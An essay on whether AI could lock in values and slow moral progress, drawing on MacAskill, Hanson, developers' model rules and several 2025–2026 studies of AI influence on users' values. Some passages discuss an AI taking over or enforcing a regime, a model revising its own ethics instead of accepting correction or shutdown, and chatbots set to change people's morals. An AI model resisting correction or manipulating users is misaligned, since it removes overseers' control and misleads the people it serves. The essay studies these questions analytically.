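Rulers would not need this ability at first. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to develop ways to secure itself for another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity."

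Enforcement might even become unnecessary. If most new minds are AI systems, their makers will choose what those minds want, and citizens designed to endorse a regime will not rebel against it. MacAskill thinks this could stop moral progress in a free society too. Sciences are said to advance as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it needs newcomers whose views their elders did not choose.

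### Hanson's criticism

Hanson agrees with much of MacAskill's book but thinks it conflates two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, competition continues until the values that compete best become the most common.

Hanson objects to the takeover scenario on the grounds that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, but their values change a great deal. Software does not die either, but programmers keep changing it and it decays. A takeover would also need something like "foom," in which a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and Hanson thinks this is unlikely.

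Storing copies and making periodic checks answers the objection about drift fairly well, because no firm or nation has been able to consult an exact copy of its founders. It also works inside a single country, so it does not require a sudden explosion in AI capability ("foom"). But it assumes that people can align an AGI with a complicated constitution and verify that they have succeeded, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

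Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. A long reflection would require an authority strong enough to stop countries from racing ahead, perhaps for centuries, and that authority could itself fix the world's values. MacAskill's book even considers international rules to keep any country from becoming too populous. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past, and the history of abolition partly supports him. MacAskill is more alert to the danger in his newer essays, where he warns that a single AGI project could end in autocracy and says he wants power spread among countries or companies. But viatopia is also supposed to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, and he has not explained who would guarantee that stability.

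### Regress and the values that seem worth fixing

A society that can still change its values can change them for the worse. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in good values may seem reckless if a fascist regime might one day take over. The best reply is that open societies can recover, while an error that AI enforced might never end. France restored slavery under Napoleon, for example, but abolished it again in 1848. This reply fails if the moral decline could also become permanent, so people who want to keep moral change possible have to defend the institutions that allow it.

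The ban on slavery looks like a value that people should make permanent anyway, but the wording matters. If an AI had permanently enforced the American ban of 1865, it would also have preserved the exception for convicted criminals. People can make a ban very hard to weaken while leaving it open to extension, although someone then has to judge which changes weaken it. Expiry dates would not suit this ban, since nobody should have to win the argument against slavery again every 20 years. MacAskill recommends them mainly for questions that people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space.

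Keeping options open is itself a value, so a policy of always doing so would lock that value in. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox": some institutions and ideas must be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Prospect defends him by distinguishing views on particular issues from "meta-values," such as a commitment to let opinions compete. The distinction helps because people in a society that protects criticism can also criticize its rules.

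But it does not make openness neutral. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, points out that many people hold closed and morally cautious views, and that taking pluralism seriously means tolerating them. He also asks who authorized MacAskill and his allies to legislate for humanity. Nobody did, and showing that an open future is good would not meet that objection. To meet it, MacAskill would need something like Kitcher's inclusive conversation, in which people who find his aims repugnant could say so and be heard.

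### Whether AI could speed up moral progress

Despite his warnings, MacAskill thinks AI advisers could help people reflect on their values and avoid serious moral errors. He guesses that society is more likely to rely on them too little than too much. A leader is better off with advisers of good moral character than with yes-men, and an AI adviser could likewise push back.

An assistant of this kind might have helped the Quaker in 1700. By looking for conflicts among accepted principles, it could have found the one between slavery and natural law without any modern values. But its training data would have contained very little from enslaved people, and Anderson's work on power suggests that an adviser that reasons well from the masters' testimony may reproduce their mistakes. Better arguments might also have had little effect on the many Britons who already disliked slavery but tolerated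 it.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should treat moral questions as open and approach them with humility. It should also avoid nudging users toward its own views, because a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on society. Claude may reach unusual conclusions in discussion, but it should normally act in conventional ways.

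The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and asks them to present several perspectives on contested questions by default. It ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

These rules address steering more directly than they address outdated values. A model can present every side of a contested question only if its makers recognize that the question is contested, and in 1700 very few people would have considered slavery a contested question.

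### Correction by humans and self-revision

A model is *corrigible* if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including retraining and shutdown. This protects people from a model with bad values, but it also means that a model whose values are better than its owners' will let them change those values back.

The alternative is a model that revises its own ethics. Forethought gives an argument for giving a model a good method of moral reflection instead of a set of moral conclusions. The model may use a somewhat flawed method to correct that method, but it is more likely to preserve a somewhat flawed moral view. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, adds that AI systems will have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar situations whether or not anyone plans for it. He wants them to do this in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, which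 can include revising a practice, as when someone decides that eating meat is wrong. But people may be unable to tell a real moral discovery from a malfunction, and a model that acts on its own conclusions may leave them no time to find out.

Anthropic's constitution generally puts safety first when aims conflict. It says Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight in the current period, on the grounds that Claude's beliefs may be mistaken or its values flawed. Claude may still disagree and argue its case. In 1700, an assistant built on this plan could have told its owners that slavery was wrong and explained why, but it would not have resisted being retrained to say otherwise. Whether anyone else heard the argument would have depended on the owners. MacAskill expects companies to prefer models that are predictable, stay close to the status quo and avoid controversy. A London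 company with slaveholding customers in Barbados would have had a strong incentive to prefer such a model.

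## What models, simulations and usage data show

Much of the argument that AI could slow moral change rests on history and on thought experiments such as the assistant built in 1700. Researchers have since modeled parts of the argument with equations and simulations, and others have studied chat logs or run experiments on users.

### An assistant that remembers its user's old values

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They treat a person's values as a point in a many-dimensional space. Another point, the "environment," represents the values that would serve people best under current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. Experience pulls the user's values toward the environment. The assistant pulls them toward its running average of her past values, which lags behind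 her current ones.

If the environment moves at a constant speed, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance:

lag = (α + λ)v / (λw)

Here v is how far the environment moves in each step of the simulation, and w is how strongly experience pulls the user toward the environment. λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, and α is how strongly the assistant influences the user. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength," which is confusing, because an assistant could serve its user's values faithfully without influencing them.

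The formula comes from adding two requirements. The record trails the user by v/λ, so the assistant pulls her back with a force of αv/λ. Experience must offset that pull and also move her forward at speed v. It is strong enough to do both only once she is v(1 + α/λ)/w behind, which is the formula rearranged.

With v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, as in the paper's simulations, the equations for a single user give these results:

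| Influence (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Steady lag | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 21 |

In this model, therefore, an influential assistant does little harm if it keeps up with its user. The numbers have no real-world units because nobody has measured α or λ for an actual assistant or established how long a step is.

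The simulations of sudden shocks show the same pattern. Recovery took much longer when α was above about 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run the environment jumped by 1.5. A weakly influenced population soon recovered, but a strongly influenced one was still far behind when the run ended 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues describe that population as trapped, but they also prove that the system always settles, and a single user facing one shift eventually settles at the new environment. The basic model thus produces long delays, not the permanent lock-in that MacAskill fears.

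Users may not notice the delay. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record stops matching their values. But greater influence does not widen that mismatch, which stays at v/λ while the user and the assistant both fall further behind the world, a situation Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap." With the default settings, the mismatch is 0.02, and people keep using the assistant more than 99 percent of the time.

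Two extensions come closer to moral change. In the first, institutions respond to public opinion, so people who lag behind also slow the environment down. If institutions respond as strongly as users learn, society moves at only a fraction of the speed that outside pressure alone would produce: half when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5. In the second, the developer gives every assistant the same fixed values, much like values set during training, and this pull never fades. Suppose two groups with no contact need opposite values, and the developer's values lie midway between them. If α, λ and the developer's pull are all 0.1, each group ends up halfway between the values it needs and the developer's.

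The model rewards fit with prevailing conditions, which is different from being morally right. Benjamin Lay would have scored badly in 1738, and someone who adapted easily to a fascist regime would score well. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values may protect people when a society starts to erode human rights. The simulation also has no births or deaths, so it cannot test MacAskill's suggestion that moral progress needs newcomers.

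The assistant in the model also cannot help users learn. It can only pull them back, so the finding that less influence is always better follows from the set-up. An assistant that pointed out the conflict between slavery and natural law would, in these terms, increase w. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant reduce its influence when its user is far from the environment. But to do that, it would need to tell which values the new conditions call for, which is usually what people disagree about in moral disputes.

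### When users and AI learn from each other

In that basic model, each assistant learns only from its own user. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI that learns from all users. Each user repeatedly measures the same unknown quantity, with some random error, and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines the users' beliefs and broadcasts the result. Each user treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although some of it came from her, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI then learns from the users' inflated confidence and broadcasts again.

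The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

where N is the number of agents, counting the AI. These λs measure trust and have nothing to do with the λ above: λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means giving another's belief the same weight as one's own. Above the threshold, old evidence multiplies faster than new evidence arrives, and the group grows ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 101 agents, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1.

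That threshold looks worryingly easy to reach, but this depends on how the AI's trust in each user changes as users are added. If the AI gave 100 users together only the weight of one, λ₁ would be 0.01, and users would have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The theorem also doesn't quantify how wrong the group will be, since any error counts as a false belief.

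The theorem also concerns beliefs about a fact, where there is a right answer that everyone can keep measuring. Even if moral realists are correct, nobody has a comparable way to measure the answers to moral questions. The double counting does carry over to morality. A society could take its AI's agreement as confirmation of its values when the AI had learned those values from the society.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted, which drew its opinions from theirs. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum:

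- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016
- whether population decline will be good for future generations
- whether *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's decision on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether people will remember Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring.

On every topic, opinions that began spread out ended up bunched near one extreme.

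The simulation shows that the loop can work through conversation, but its set-up made convergence likely. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, used the same model for every role, and introduced no new evidence from outside. A simulation without such evidence leaves out much of what changed minds about slavery, including enslaved people's testimony and revolts.

### What people type into chatbots

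Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who used ChatGPT's models free in exchange for sharing their logs. The version they studied has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They looked for *diversity loss*, a measured fall in the variety of ideas in a population, which they treat as an early sign of lock-in. To measure it, they extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and general ones near the trunk. Users' messages count as diverse if two concepts drawn from them at random are usually on distant branches. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

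If the feedback loop is real, diversity should fall faster after a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. Qiu and colleagues therefore checked whether the trend bent on the dates when the site switched versions. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the switch caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downward at all three updates they could test. On several other measures, the result for the last update was weak, and on one it went in the opposite direction. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

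Overall, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference.

Even a clear fall in diversity would be hard to interpret. The study measured what people brought up, and someone who raises fewer moral topics with a chatbot may hold the same opinions as before. Less diversity can also be an improvement, as when nearly everyone came to agree that slavery is wrong. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so they are several generations old.

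Later work also raises doubts about the data. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger version of WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat contains far too many expert users to represent the public. They also followed about 12,000 Copilot users during 2024. Individuals hardly changed their habits, while the user population changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently. A trend in pooled data may therefore reflect the arrival of new users rather than changes in existing ones. Qiu and colleagues guard against this by analysing individual users, but those results are among their weaker ones.

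Other usage data are mixed. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users and found that people settle early into fixed ways of addressing a chatbot. But *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people raised a wider range of topics with ChatGPT over time, especially after the release of GPT-4o. Both can be true, since a person can raise new topics while still addressing the chatbot in the same few ways. Neither study measured how varied people's moral opinions were.

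*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on moral deference. The study used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe cases, in which users systematically handed their moral judgments to the AI, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for a verdict, for example on whether a partner was abusive, and rarely disputed the answer.

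Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user had actually made a judgment at odds with their own values. This is weak evidence that such cases do not occur, because the study could detect them only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than usual to those in which they risked handing over their judgment. That fits Kenward and Sinclair's prediction that companies will find it profitable to build machines people can rely on, though the low rates suggest that few people yet rely heavily on them for moral verdicts.

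### Experiments on users' values

Randomized trials, unlike usage logs, can show what users would have thought without AI. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to move to another city for a better job when one's partner likes the current city. Before giving their second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

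On a questionnaire immediately afterward, the people who had chatted gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 1-to-6 scale and came mainly from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power. All three companies' models moved people in much the same direction. By the third dilemma, which everyone answered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues did not detect participants' value rankings or advice becoming more alike, but the trial was small and could have missed a modest convergence. The chats took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

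An effect that fades so quickly will not change a society's values through one conversation. It could matter more if people consult a chatbot whenever they face a dilemma, because the effect would then be present each time they decide.

A chatbot instructed to persuade had a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after chats with a control chatbot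 about other subjects, though participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

Teng and colleagues report further analyses ruling out the possibility that some of the change was just the ordinary tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time. This was a concern because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle. The comparison chats alone could not rule it out, since their results combined high and low ratings in one average. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when someone sets it to change people's morals, which is closer to a ruler's use of AI than to everyday advice.

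AI can also change the opinions people express without changing the ones they hold. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an AI model. Heavy use of the model was associated with an increase of nearly 70 percent in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm view may have relied on it more.

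A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem. Three AI models revised 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models made large changes that moved the essays in a common direction, whereas the students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction. Minorities have usually changed majorities' minds by arguing in public, so tools that soften arguments could slow moral change even if they left people's private convictions unchanged.

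AI can also unsettle opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which a chatbot that consistently opposed participants' arguments shifted their opinions more than one that reinforced them. The researchers see a trade-off between encouraging people to reconsider and keeping their trust, so companies may hesitate to offer a chatbot that opposes its users.

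### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

One attempted remedy is to train AI on how values have changed, so that it does not simply repeat the present. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, assembled 38 gigabytes of historical text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two language models to stand in for the people of the time. They then compared models' values along 19 dimensions and set three tasks:

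- *Follow*: keep an AI's values close to people's as the centuries pass.
- *Predict*: bring the AI's values close to those of later centuries, using only evidence available so far.
- *Coevolve*: do well when the AI also influences the simulated people, with a higher score the closer those people come to the values of later centuries.

The simplest method retrained the AI on each century's preferences as they arrived. Another projected the trend in preferences forward and trained the AI on the projection. Projection added little. On the prediction task, the best score was 31.7 with plain retraining and 31.3 with projection. On the task with mutual influence, projection scored slightly higher, 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers call these results exploratory and concede that their historical models captured real trends in values only to a limited extent.

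A better projection would still not distinguish progress from change, because the last two tasks measure progress by closeness to later values. The researchers describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral," but assuming that later values are better is itself a moral judgment, and often a wrong one. On that assumption, Napoleon's restoration of slavery in 1802 would have counted as progress until France abolished slavery again in 1848. The historical texts also show religion becoming much less prominent after the seventeenth century. A projection can extend that trend, but judging whether it is an improvement requires a standard that the texts do not provide.

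Projection is also least useful when it matters most. Britain's slave trade was growing in 1700 and kept growing for decades. An AI that extended the trend would have predicted more slavery. The evidence of eventual abolition was in the objections of a few Quakers and the resistance of enslaved people, whose views barely appear in the printed record.

It might be more promising to search history for changes that later generations questioned and decided to keep. This would roughly follow Kitcher's test, under which a change is progressive if it survives further inquiry. It would work only for periods when people remained free to reconsider. If AI locked in a set of values, people in every later century would share them, and they would look like progress by ProgressGym's measure.
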